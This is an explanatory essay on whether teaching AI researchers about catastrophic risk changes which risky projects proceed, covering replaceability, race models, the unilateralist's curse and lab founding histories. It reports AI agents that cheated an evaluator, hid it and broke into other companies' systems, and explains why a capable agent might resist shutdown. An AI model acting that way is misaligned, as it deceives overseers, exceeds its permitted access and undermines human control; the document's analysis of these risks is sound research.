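# Educating AI researchers about catastrophic risk, and what individuals can do

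## What is meant by catastrophic risk, AI researchers and educating them

Educating AI researchers about catastrophic risk means explaining to the people who design and train advanced AI systems how those systems could contribute to a global disaster. Advocates argue that researchers have a large say in what gets built and will choose differently if they understand the danger. Critics doubt the danger, or doubt that knowing about it would change how researchers work.

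Concern about catastrophic risk from AI is nearly as old as the field. Seth Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to I. J. Good, an early AI researcher who wrote in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". After early forecasts of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical problems, and some came to fear that talking about far-off machines would damage their respectability. Interest revived after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. By September 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, had published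 a brief on the subject, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

### Three routes to a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The term excludes most of the harm AI already causes, such as fraud or biased decisions, which can ruin lives without threatening everyone at once.

One route to catastrophe is misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm on purpose. For example, a small group with little training in biology might ask a chatbot how to make a dangerous pathogen and get help with mistakes it could not have diagnosed alone. Specialists call this uplift. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines it as AI significantly increasing the ability of states or other groups to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological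 or nuclear weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Those tests did not establish that the models do help novices, and the report adds that it remains hard to judge how far material barriers still stop people who want these weapons.

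Misaligned AI systems could also cause a catastrophe. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. For example, a system told to score well on a test might tamper with the marking because that is easier than answering the questions. Something similar happened between May and July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face, with no human directing the individual steps. The press release for the UN brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions that combined in this incident: a misaligned goal, the capability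 to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel also grants that the default explanation is simpler, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and it gives no probability for anything worse.

Whether such an incident counts as "loss of control" depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses it for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The summer's incident does not meet the stricter definition, since people halted it. Whether it meets the panel's definition is debatable, because that depends on whether people could control the system reliably.

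An AI system with a harmless task might still resist its operators. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the prediction that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. Suppose three people move to a new city, one to open a bakery, one to study law and one to look after a sick father. All three will want to stay alive and to have some savings and a working phone, even if they don't value the money or the phone for its own sake. Similarly, an AI agent can't finish booking flights or curing a disease if someone switches it off halfway through. So an agent that plans well enough has a reason to stay switched on, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The argument worries people because money, computing power and access to other machines are also useful for nearly any task.

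The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's influential version of the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For example, a key to every house in the city would slightly raise the baker's chance of success, but it does not follow that the baker has good reason to steal one. The argument has to specify how much help is enough, and compared with what, before we can conclude that a capable agent will pursue something that helps a little.

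The remaining route is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A company might set a thousand agents to work overnight on the training code for its next model. By morning they would have run more experiments than the staff could read about in a month, so the staff would approve a summary. If a flaw had slipped in, the next model would inherit it and then help to build the one after. This could go wrong even if no single system behaved badly, because people can't check the work as fast as the agents do it. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically, and they give AI speeding up AI research as an example of how it could accelerate. Some writers do not treat this as a separate route. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* puts systems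 that recursively improve themselves under loss of control. The distinction is still useful, because a researcher can accept that today's models are well behaved and still worry about the pace of AI research.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

The term "AI researcher" covers people with different jobs. Academics publish, teach, and choose topics that grants will pay for. Engineers and scientists at frontier companies, the firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models, do much of their work in secret and answer to managers. Safety researchers work in universities, frontier companies, charities and government institutes. An explanation of instrumental convergence may be new to a professor who works on medical images but will bore a safety researcher in the same department. These differences also affect surveys, since one that recruits people through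 their conference papers will miss engineers who never publish.

Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, for instance by finding a way to train a larger model on the same chips. Safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm, for instance by testing whether a model will help with a weapon. Plenty of research does both. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. This counts as safety research because it steers a model towards what people want, including refusing some requests. It also turned raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, and so into products. Bengio and colleagues report that techniques applied after a model's initial training, of which this is one, account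 for a growing share of capability gains. An advocate who asks a researcher to "move from capabilities to safety" may therefore be asking for something ill-defined.

The type of research people do also doesn't determine their motive. Baum distinguishes "intellectualists", who want to develop AI for its intellectual merit, from "societalists", who want to develop it for its effects on society. Both can be found in either kind of research. Baum says many scientists and engineers see intellectual merit as what wins grants and places in top journals, and social effects as other people's responsibility. If he is right, a researcher may fully understand the argument about catastrophe and still not see the risk as part of their job.

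### Informing, persuading and pressing

"Educating" can mean informing, persuading or pressuring, and people who object to one of these often have another in mind. An advocate informs listeners if they can afterwards restate the argument and its weak points, and persuades them if they come to believe the conclusion. An advocate pressures listeners if they act because refusing would cost them money or damage their reputation, whether or not their beliefs change.

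Informing researchers is different from persuading or pressuring them. On this definition, a seminar succeeds if someone leaves it well informed but unconvinced. *IABIED Book Review*, a post about the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, aims to inform by summarising and evaluating both the book's core arguments and its critics' main counterarguments. Some opponents of frontier AI development, by contrast, openly want to lower the social standing of the people who do it, reasoning that nobody can take away their salaries. That pressure could lead a researcher to quit without learning anything about AI.

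A talk can be accurate and still fail to inform its audience by the definition above. Suppose a speaker tells a room of engineers that several companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. This is true, but the speaker does not mention how hard it is to judge what material barriers still do to stop such novices. The engineers can then repeat the argument but cannot say where it is weak. The speaker has persuaded them by choosing what to include, and the speaker's honesty does not change that, because the definition depends on what listeners can do afterwards. The same applies to a reassuring talk. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, but they drew on evidence published before December 2025. A speaker who quotes them today without the date,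 or without the incident of the following summer, leaves out the best reply to their claim.

Speakers can't be required to mention every objection, since every talk leaves something out and a geology lecturer needn't address the flat Earth. A workable requirement covers the objections that a well-informed colleague would expect to change the conclusion or the speaker's confidence in it. A speaker with only twenty minutes can name the strongest one and say where to read about it, though people will still disagree about which is strongest, especially on a subject where experts disagree this widely. Speakers also have a practical reason to mention these objections, because an engineer who later hears a missing one from a colleague will trust the speaker less on everything else.

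### Baum's extrinsic and intrinsic measures

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) is the fullest early treatment of how to influence AI researchers. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, separates the technical problem of designing safe AI from the social problem of getting researchers to choose the safe design. He divides measures for the social problem into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures are rules or incentives that steer researchers regardless of what they want, such as a law that forbids a design or a grant that rewards one. Intrinsic measures aim to make researchers want to build safer AI.

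Baum argues that people had neglected intrinsic measures, since the literature dealt mostly with regulation and institutional policy. He also argues that extrinsic measures depend on intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures generally presuppose that researchers do not want to comply, so someone has to monitor and punish them, and whether this works can depend on how researchers react. For example, laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs succeed although the police hardly ever enforce them. Some believe that a ban on burning the American flag might lead to more burning, because it would turn the act into a protest against the ban. Baum adds in a note that penalties face a further difficulty with catastrophic risk, because none could compensate for the damage and, in the extreme case, nobody would be alive to impose one.

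The argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Baum says there was little research on promoting beneficial AI, and he takes his examples from better-studied fields such as environmental protection. The flag example is a guess about a law that does not exist. None of this shows how AI researchers respond to such measures.

He describes several intrinsic measures. The most ambitious is to change social norms so that researchers expect one another to care about safety, for example by building up groups and conferences that openly promote it. In the later paper, Baum argues that this will often work better than persuading researchers one at a time. He adds that such norms may last, because people who get used to asking about the social effects of today's systems may go on asking as the systems grow more powerful. The first of the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI,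 is that research should aim at "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017) presents it as the principle from which all the others derive. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) calls on scientists to develop ethical norms for AI research together and to draw attention to developers who keep to them. That people were still calling for such norms eight years after Asilomar suggests that it is easier to write a norm down than to get researchers to adopt it.

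Baum also proposes using respected messengers, because researchers listen more to some people than to others. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* recalls that people first dismissed the subject as a concern of internet crackpots, then, after Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced concern, replied that no real expert in the field agreed. This is one partisan's recollection, but it fits Baum's point. Baum also suggests enlisting allies such as car makers and the military, which want AI that works safely and can offer researchers funding.

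Framing concerns how a message describes the situation. Baum wants advocates to stop calling AI development a race, because the word implies that someone will win, while hurried development may produce only an unsafe machine. He also wants them to treat researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and to make clear that attention to safety does not threaten their jobs. A related proposal is to get researchers to say in public that they care about safe AI and to remind them when they fall short, in the hope that the discomfort brings their beliefs into line with their words. This is an intrinsic measure by Baum's definition, though it involves very little informing.

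The last is stigma, which attaches shame to AI that is not beneficial. It doesn't fit neatly into the scheme. In his notes, Baum classes social sanctions as extrinsic because they damage reputation, but he allows that they can also help a norm to form. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) also lists praise and criticism as social incentives, alongside economic ones, that can change how companies see their risks and opportunities. Stigma works through pressure, at least at first, and it risks the reaction in the flag-burning example, where people who feel attacked defend what they do. It also undercuts the framing Baum recommends, because an advocate will struggle to tell the same engineers that they are good people and that their work is shameful.

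## The argument that researchers' attitudes decide which risky projects go ahead

The usual reason for educating AI researchers, instead of politicians or the public, is that researchers can refuse. A company cannot train a dangerous model if nobody who knows how will do the work. The argument has four premises:

1. Risky AI projects depend on skilled people who are hard to replace.
2. Those people's beliefs about risk affect where they work and what they agree to do.
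3. Replacements and rivals do not cancel the effect of their refusal.
4. Concern about catastrophe makes people cautious rather than eager to build the technology first.

If all four premises hold, changing what researchers believe about catastrophic risk will change which risky projects go ahead, or at least how soon. Each premise is a matter of degree, so the conclusion could be true even if the effect is tiny. A mistake about the last premise would do the most harm, because if concern makes people want to build first, educating them speeds up the projects that advocates hope to stop. If the mistake is only that researchers are easy to replace, educating them wastes some effort.

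Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives the argument much of its support. She wrote the essay because people who feared extinction from AI were, in her experience, willing to try to design a perfectly safe superintelligence but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She uses "slowing down" to mean anything from cutting general funding to halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. The methods she lists include persuading researchers to stop and helping researchers act together if they already think their work could kill everyone. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she says she doesn't have much evidence for this.

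### How hard researchers are to replace

Much of the knowledge at a frontier AI company is in its employees' heads. An engineer who remembers why one training run failed can prevent the same failure in the next, but a newcomer with the same degree can't. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. Their co-authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, who are well placed to judge. But their argument supports the premise only for researchers as a group, and doesn't show how much any one of them matters.

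Grace makes a more general case that technology depends on people's choices. Alexander Fleming noticed what mould did to bacteria in 1928, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The eleven-year delay suggests that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. The example is less reassuring for AI, because nobody was spending a fortune on mould in the 1930s, whereas Chan and colleagues put current investment by frontier AI companies, as a share of the American economy, above that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Companies with that much money can spend heavily on recruiting people to do the work.

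When one worker withdraws from a labour market, employers raise pay a little and draw in someone else, so total employment falls by less than one job. In the standard economic model, the fall is d/(d + s), where d measures how strongly employers' demand responds to pay and s measures how strongly the supply of qualified people responds. If the two are equal, a withdrawal removes half a job. If supply responds only a quarter as strongly as demand, because the skill takes years to acquire, it removes 80% of a job. The argument therefore depends on s being small relative to d. This is more plausible for people who have led a large training run than for recent graduates, who enter the market in large numbers every summer.

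A shortage of computing power could also limit progress more than a shortage of researchers. If a company has more ideas than it has chips to test them on, it might lose only its least promising experiments when a researcher leaves. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. But a shortage of chips also makes it more important to choose the right experiments, so a company may need fewer researchers while the best ones become more valuable.

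### How automated AI research changes their bargaining power

The strongest reason to doubt that researchers are hard to replace is that companies are already automating parts of their work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

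Writing code is only part of research, so a broader measure is more useful. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. "Led" means that the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work without human involvement. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how much AI contributed to them, and had a separate Claude model grade the result. Claude models were therefore assessing Claude's own contribution, which is a reason to trust the trend more than the exact percentage.

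OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Success rates are more informative than running time, because an agent can run all night without achieving anything. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise may come from better delegation.

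OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, so respondents may have overstated how many colleagues they would give up. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a company must give way whenever a few engineers object. Junior researchers seem to have lost the most bargaining power. The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* quotes Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, as saying he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

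Automation can also strengthen the position of the researchers who remain. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the bottleneck. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents produce is high-level planning. Anthropic also sees judgement as its staff's remaining advantage, such as knowing which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. When a senior researcher leaves now, the lab may lose that person's direction of a dozen agents as well as their own work.

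How long researchers' attitudes continue to decide which risky projects go ahead depends on whether AI systems learn to exercise the same judgement. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. In November 2025 its best model made a better choice than the human 51% of the time. By April 2026 another model did so 64% of the time. The results don't show that the models have better judgement than the staff, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, but the models improved noticeably in five months.

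Even if each remaining researcher matters more, a company may need the consent of fewer people. Suppose 5,000 people in the world can do a certain kind of work and nine in ten refuse. A project that needs 1,000 of them can hire at most 500, so it stalls. If automation cuts the need to 100, there are five willing people for every post, although nobody has changed their mind. Chan and colleagues raise a related worry about governments, where automation could reduce how much human cooperation someone needs to seize power.

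Automated AI research weakens the first premise and will probably weaken it further. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that months-long research projects will be automated in mid-2028. Shortages of chips or data could delay this. But a student who starts a doctorate today may finish it after researchers have lost most of their leverage, so an advocate who relies on researchers refusing risky work has more reason to talk to senior staff at frontier companies than to first-year students.

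### Whether beliefs about risk affect what researchers do

Being hard to replace gives researchers power only if they act on what they believe. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers' views for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 524 (17%) replied. Each respondent was asked about two of three kinds of military work. Among those asked about each, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for logistics. Researchers evidently distinguish between military projects even when the projects use similar skills.

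Respondents who opposed a kind of work then said what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Among opponents of work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project, 42% (31% of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing.

Almost any company would have to reconsider if a third of its research staff walked out, but ticking a box in a survey takes no sacrifice. The option "resign or threaten to resign" also groups people who would quit with people who would only threaten to. The respondents were more likely to work in academia than the people who didn't reply, and academics seldom face this choice. Researchers who feel strongly about ethics may also have been keener to answer. The survey therefore shows that many researchers in 2019 thought refusal was a proper response to work they considered wrong, but not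 how many would have refused.

Refusing work because of catastrophic risk is also harder than refusing to build a weapon. An autonomous weapon has an obvious purpose, so an engineer can see when the company starts to build one. A frontier model that might help someone make a pathogen will also debug code and explain tax forms, and no manager will ask engineers to build a model that escapes human control. An engineer who refuses has to give up a good job over a harm that may never happen. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents who wanted more priority for AI safety were more likely to support reviewing research for harm before publication. This evidence is slightly more relevant because it links concern about AI safety with accepting limits on one's own work. It doesn't show that the concern came first, since a cautious person would probably favour both.

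Grace observes that many people are already intellectually convinced of the danger but haven't let it affect their behaviour, and that a lot of people from AI safety have gone on to work on capabilities or even run the companies. She takes this as good news, because advocates can help people act on what they already think. A pessimist could say that the same people prove belief isn't what is missing. Grace lists motives that compete with belief in the danger. Working out how to build a mind is deeply interesting, and someone who expects AI to cure ageing may not want to miss the cure by a few years.

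The premise survives these objections in a weaker form, which requires only that beliefs change behaviour on average. Resignation is the most dramatic change, but a worried engineer might also move to another team or insist on one more test before a release. There is some recent evidence of such changes. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, to staff moving into safety work and to the aftermath of the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Managers may have ordered some of those moves, but researchers' work still changed a good deal during the months when the danger became more vivid.

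### What happens when a researcher is replaced

People thinking of leaving a job are usually told that somebody else will do it. The extent to which this is true is called replaceability, and it is rarely all or nothing. Suppose an engineer leaves at the start of a two-year project, and the company takes three months to find a replacement, who is 90% as productive. The project loses three months of work during the search and a tenth of the remaining 21 months, or 2.1 months. The total loss is 5.1 months out of 24, about 21% of what the engineer would have produced.

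The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the company needs a year to find a replacement who is only 70% as productive, it loses 65% of one person's output. If it finds an equal within a month, it loses 4%. On a team of a hundred people who contribute equally, losing 21% of one person's output delays a two-year project by about a day and a half. One engineer who leaves therefore won't stop a project, but the effect isn't zero. The effect should also grow faster than the number of people who leave, because a company that can replace one specialist in three months probably can't replace fifty at once.

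Measuring the effect on the whole industry would require following everyone who moves. If the replacement comes from another frontier company, that company now has the vacancy, and the industry is still short of a person. If the replacement used to design online advertisements, frontier AI research has gained someone it would not otherwise have had. The engineer who left may do safety research, which adds a benefit that the calculation omits, or may join a competitor, which cancels most of the effect of leaving. The replacement may also care less about safety, in which case a project could lose the only colleague who would have objected to a shortcut, as well as a fifth of one person's output.

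Companies can redirect computing power as easily as they replace people. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed, so the total hardly changed. The restriction still served its purpose of moving work away from the model that had caused concern. Researchers who boycott one project could have the same effect, making the company's work safer without slowing it much.

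### Rivals and the unilateralist's curse

Researchers' refusal can stop a dangerous project at one company, but another company may still go ahead with it. Suppose ten independent groups could each build something dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten abstain is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. If education lowers each group's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to about 10%.

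Education reduces the risk much less if it misses one group. If nine groups each have a 1% chance of going ahead and a tenth has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 54%. It would have been 68% with the nine still at 5%, so educating them lowered it by 14 percentage points. Bringing the tenth group down from 50% to 5%, with the others still at 5%, would have lowered it by 28 points. This is awkward for advocates of education, because the people who most need a seminar on catastrophic risk are the least likely to attend one.

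The total chance also depends on how independently the groups decide. If all ten read the same papers and would reach the same decision, a 5% chance for each group means a total chance of only 5%. Real companies are somewhere between full independence and identical decisions, and they also react to each other. One company starting can push others to start, and a public refusal might give them an excuse to wait.

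The example takes the groups' chances as given. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain where they might come from in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, any of several agents can undertake an initiative alone, and all want only what is best for the world. The initiative has a true value V, which is the same whoever undertakes it. Nobody knows V, so each agent estimates it and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, and the errors are independent and average zero.

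Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. An agent holds back when the error is too small to make the estimate positive, which happens with probability F(−V). With N agents, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose the initiative is harmful, with V equal to −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is 58% with five agents and 82% with ten. This effect is called the unilateralist's curse, and it occurs even though no agent in the model is reckless or selfish. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and with more agents it becomes more likely that the most optimistic one is badly mistaken.

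In the model, informing researchers makes harmful initiatives less likely without frightening anyone, because better information reduces the errors in their judgments. If the standard deviation of those errors falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance that at least one of ten agents undertakes the same harmful initiative drops from 82% to 21%, even though their average opinion hasn't changed.

Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest that the agents pool their evidence before anyone acts. Each agent can allow for the chance that whoever acts has overestimated the benefits, much as the winner of an auction has usually overestimated the prize. An agent about to act alone should ask why all the others, with evidence of their own, decided against it. In the example, each of ten agents would have to require an estimate of about +1.1, instead of anything above zero, to bring the group's risk back to the 16%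 of a single agent.

The curse also works in reverse, though advocates of refusal mention this less often. If any one agent can block an initiative, the most pessimistic agent decides for everyone. Suppose a project fails if any one of its ten engineers quits. By the same arithmetic, if the project is beneficial, with V equal to +1, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will quit by mistake. Researchers who are harder to replace should therefore be more careful about refusing because of a private hunch.

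The model fits AI companies imperfectly. Their researchers read much of the same evidence, so their errors are not independent, and companies want money and prestige as well as a good outcome for the world. Many builders would also reject the assumption that a project's value is the same whoever undertakes it, because they think a powerful AI system would be safer in their hands than in a competitor's.

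Even if a determined rival exists, a refusal may delay the danger. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who feared that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replies that a year is worth having, because safety research continues, governments change, and public opinion can move fast, as it did in February 2020 when people realised that a pandemic was coming. She suspects that people who disagree have a common bad habit of treating any delay short of forever as no delay at all. Her reply is convincing if people use the year well, but she grants that some think safety research is more productive when AI is more advanced, which would make a delay now less useful than one later.

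### Whether concern makes people cautious

A researcher frightened by the risk might quit, or might conclude that good people should build the technology first. Grace examines the choice with a series of simple games between two sides, each of which can build or hold back. In the arms race, a side loses 1 unit by building, and takes 10 units from the other if it builds alone. In what she calls the suicide race, everyone loses 10 units if anybody builds. She then combines the two, so that building has a 50% chance of causing catastrophe and otherwise leads to the arms race. The table gives the payoff to one side.

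| What happens | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other side builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both sides build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the other side does. In the suicide race, holding back is always better, so having a rival is no reason to build. In the mixed game, each side does best by copying the other. Grace concludes that AI development is far from obviously an arms race, and that people who assume it is one have not considered how likely a catastrophe is.

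Her numbers also imply that teaching researchers about the risk may not change what they should do. In this game, a side should build whatever its rival does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, copy its rival if the chance is between 45% and 90%, and always hold back only if it is above 90%. A seminar that raised someone's estimate from 10% to 30% would therefore leave building as their best choice.

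Grace stresses that she made the payoffs up and that human extinction would be much worse than ten times the cost of the research. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, a side should build regardless of what its rival does only when the chance of catastrophe is below about 1%. But the threshold above which it should never build stays at 90%, because the catastrophe strikes whether one side builds or both do. Between those thresholds, what a worried person should do depends on what they expect the rival to do. Someone who becomes convinced of the danger but still expects others to build has a reason to join them.

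This conclusion relies on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. Suppose instead that each project carries an independent 10% chance of catastrophe. Joining the race then raises the total chance from 10% to 19%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units, the extra nine percentage points add an expected loss of 90 units, while building can save at most the 10 units that the rival would have taken. Holding back is now better even if the rival goes ahead. So two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and what competitors will do but still disagree about whether to start a company, because one thinks the new company would add to the danger and the other thinks it would displace a worse one.

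People who favour racing usually reply that a rival might also have worse values, and that with the whole future at stake even a small difference is worth fighting over. Grace built a somewhat richer model to test this. In one of her scenarios, misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and the rival is also more likely to use a victory badly. Although these assumptions seem to favour racing, the best policy in the model is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because half of the safety work also benefits the rival. Grace calls the models flawed, and the result would change if the rival ignored other people's safety research. The models are useful mainly for showing how unreliable intuitions about races are.

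Companies may still feel that they have no choice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in summer 2026 for an international way to pace AI development, while accepting that no company could afford to slow down alone. These people are concerned, and by their own account they keep building. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists five conditions that help companies out of such a trap:

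- they trust one another
- they gain a lot if they all cooperate
- they lose little if others fail to reciprocate
- they gain little by exploiting others' restraint
- they all lose heavily if nobody cooperates

Educating researchers about catastrophe mostly helps with the last. It does little to build trust, and a researcher who learns how powerful AI could become may decide that there is more to gain from exploiting others' restraint.

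### Whether warnings helped to create the leading AI companies

The strongest evidence against the fourth premise is that people who worried about AI founded several of the frontier companies. DeepMind, founded in 2010, is the weakest example. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". These concerns didn't deter him from starting the company, but this doesn't show that they were his reason for starting it. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis had long wanted to understand intelligence for its own sake.

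OpenAI is a clearer case. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and others launched OpenAI in December. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind get funding.

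Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement, they explain that they expected AI's impact to be comparable to the industrial revolution's and "aren't confident it will go well". They also argue that some safety research requires access to the most capable models, which gives a company devoted to safety a reason to build them.

Founders benefit from describing their motives as noble, and Altman's message about Yudkowsky was partly a tease, since Yudkowsky wants companies like OpenAI to stop. Altman's 2015 email is better evidence because he wrote it in private, before there was a company to defend, but he was also trying to win over Musk, who was known to fear Google's lead. On balance, the founders' statements make it likely that warnings contributed to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and possible that they helped DeepMind.

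It is harder to say whether the warnings made AI arrive sooner. Google was already investing heavily in AI, which was Altman's point, and progress was attracting money from people who had never heard of Yudkowsky. Without the warnings, there might have been just as much research at other labs. But OpenAI and Anthropic also became strong competitors, and each additional competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Each is also one more group that might make a disastrous mistake, which is the problem the unilateralist's curse describes.

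Defenders of these companies point out that they employ many safety researchers and publish findings that embarrass them. According to Axios, in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. A company founded by people who had never worried about catastrophe might have done none of this. The value of these efforts depends on what the safety researchers would otherwise have done, and on whether their presence changes what the company builds. Grace is sceptical that it does, because if superhuman systems would pursue unacceptable goals whoever built them, the good intentions of the person who switches one on make little difference. She adds that the world is more complicated than such arguments, and that she would still place a high value on being present when decisions are made.

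The examples are also unusual because Altman and Musk could raise enough money to start a company, while most researchers can only choose among the jobs on offer. A talk to engineers is therefore less likely to produce another OpenAI than a talk to investors, though it may well lead some engineers to work for Anthropic. Altman's email combined the belief that AI was dangerous with the belief that nobody could stop it. An advocate who teaches researchers about the danger without challenging the belief that AI can't be stopped gives them the same reason to build AI that Altman had.

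## Cases in which scientists tried to stop or redirect a project

Altman's belief that nobody could stop AI can be partly checked against history, because scientists have tried to stop or redirect dangerous projects before and have sometimes succeeded. These attempts differed mainly in how many rivals the scientists faced, how much they gave up by holding back, and whether they could tell if others were cheating.

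### Keeping fission secret, 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that if a particle made an atomic nucleus release two more particles, and each of those struck another nucleus, the resulting chain reaction could release enormous energy. He feared from the start that someone would use it for bombs. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the participants' papers and interviews, describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted money. They also thought the reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

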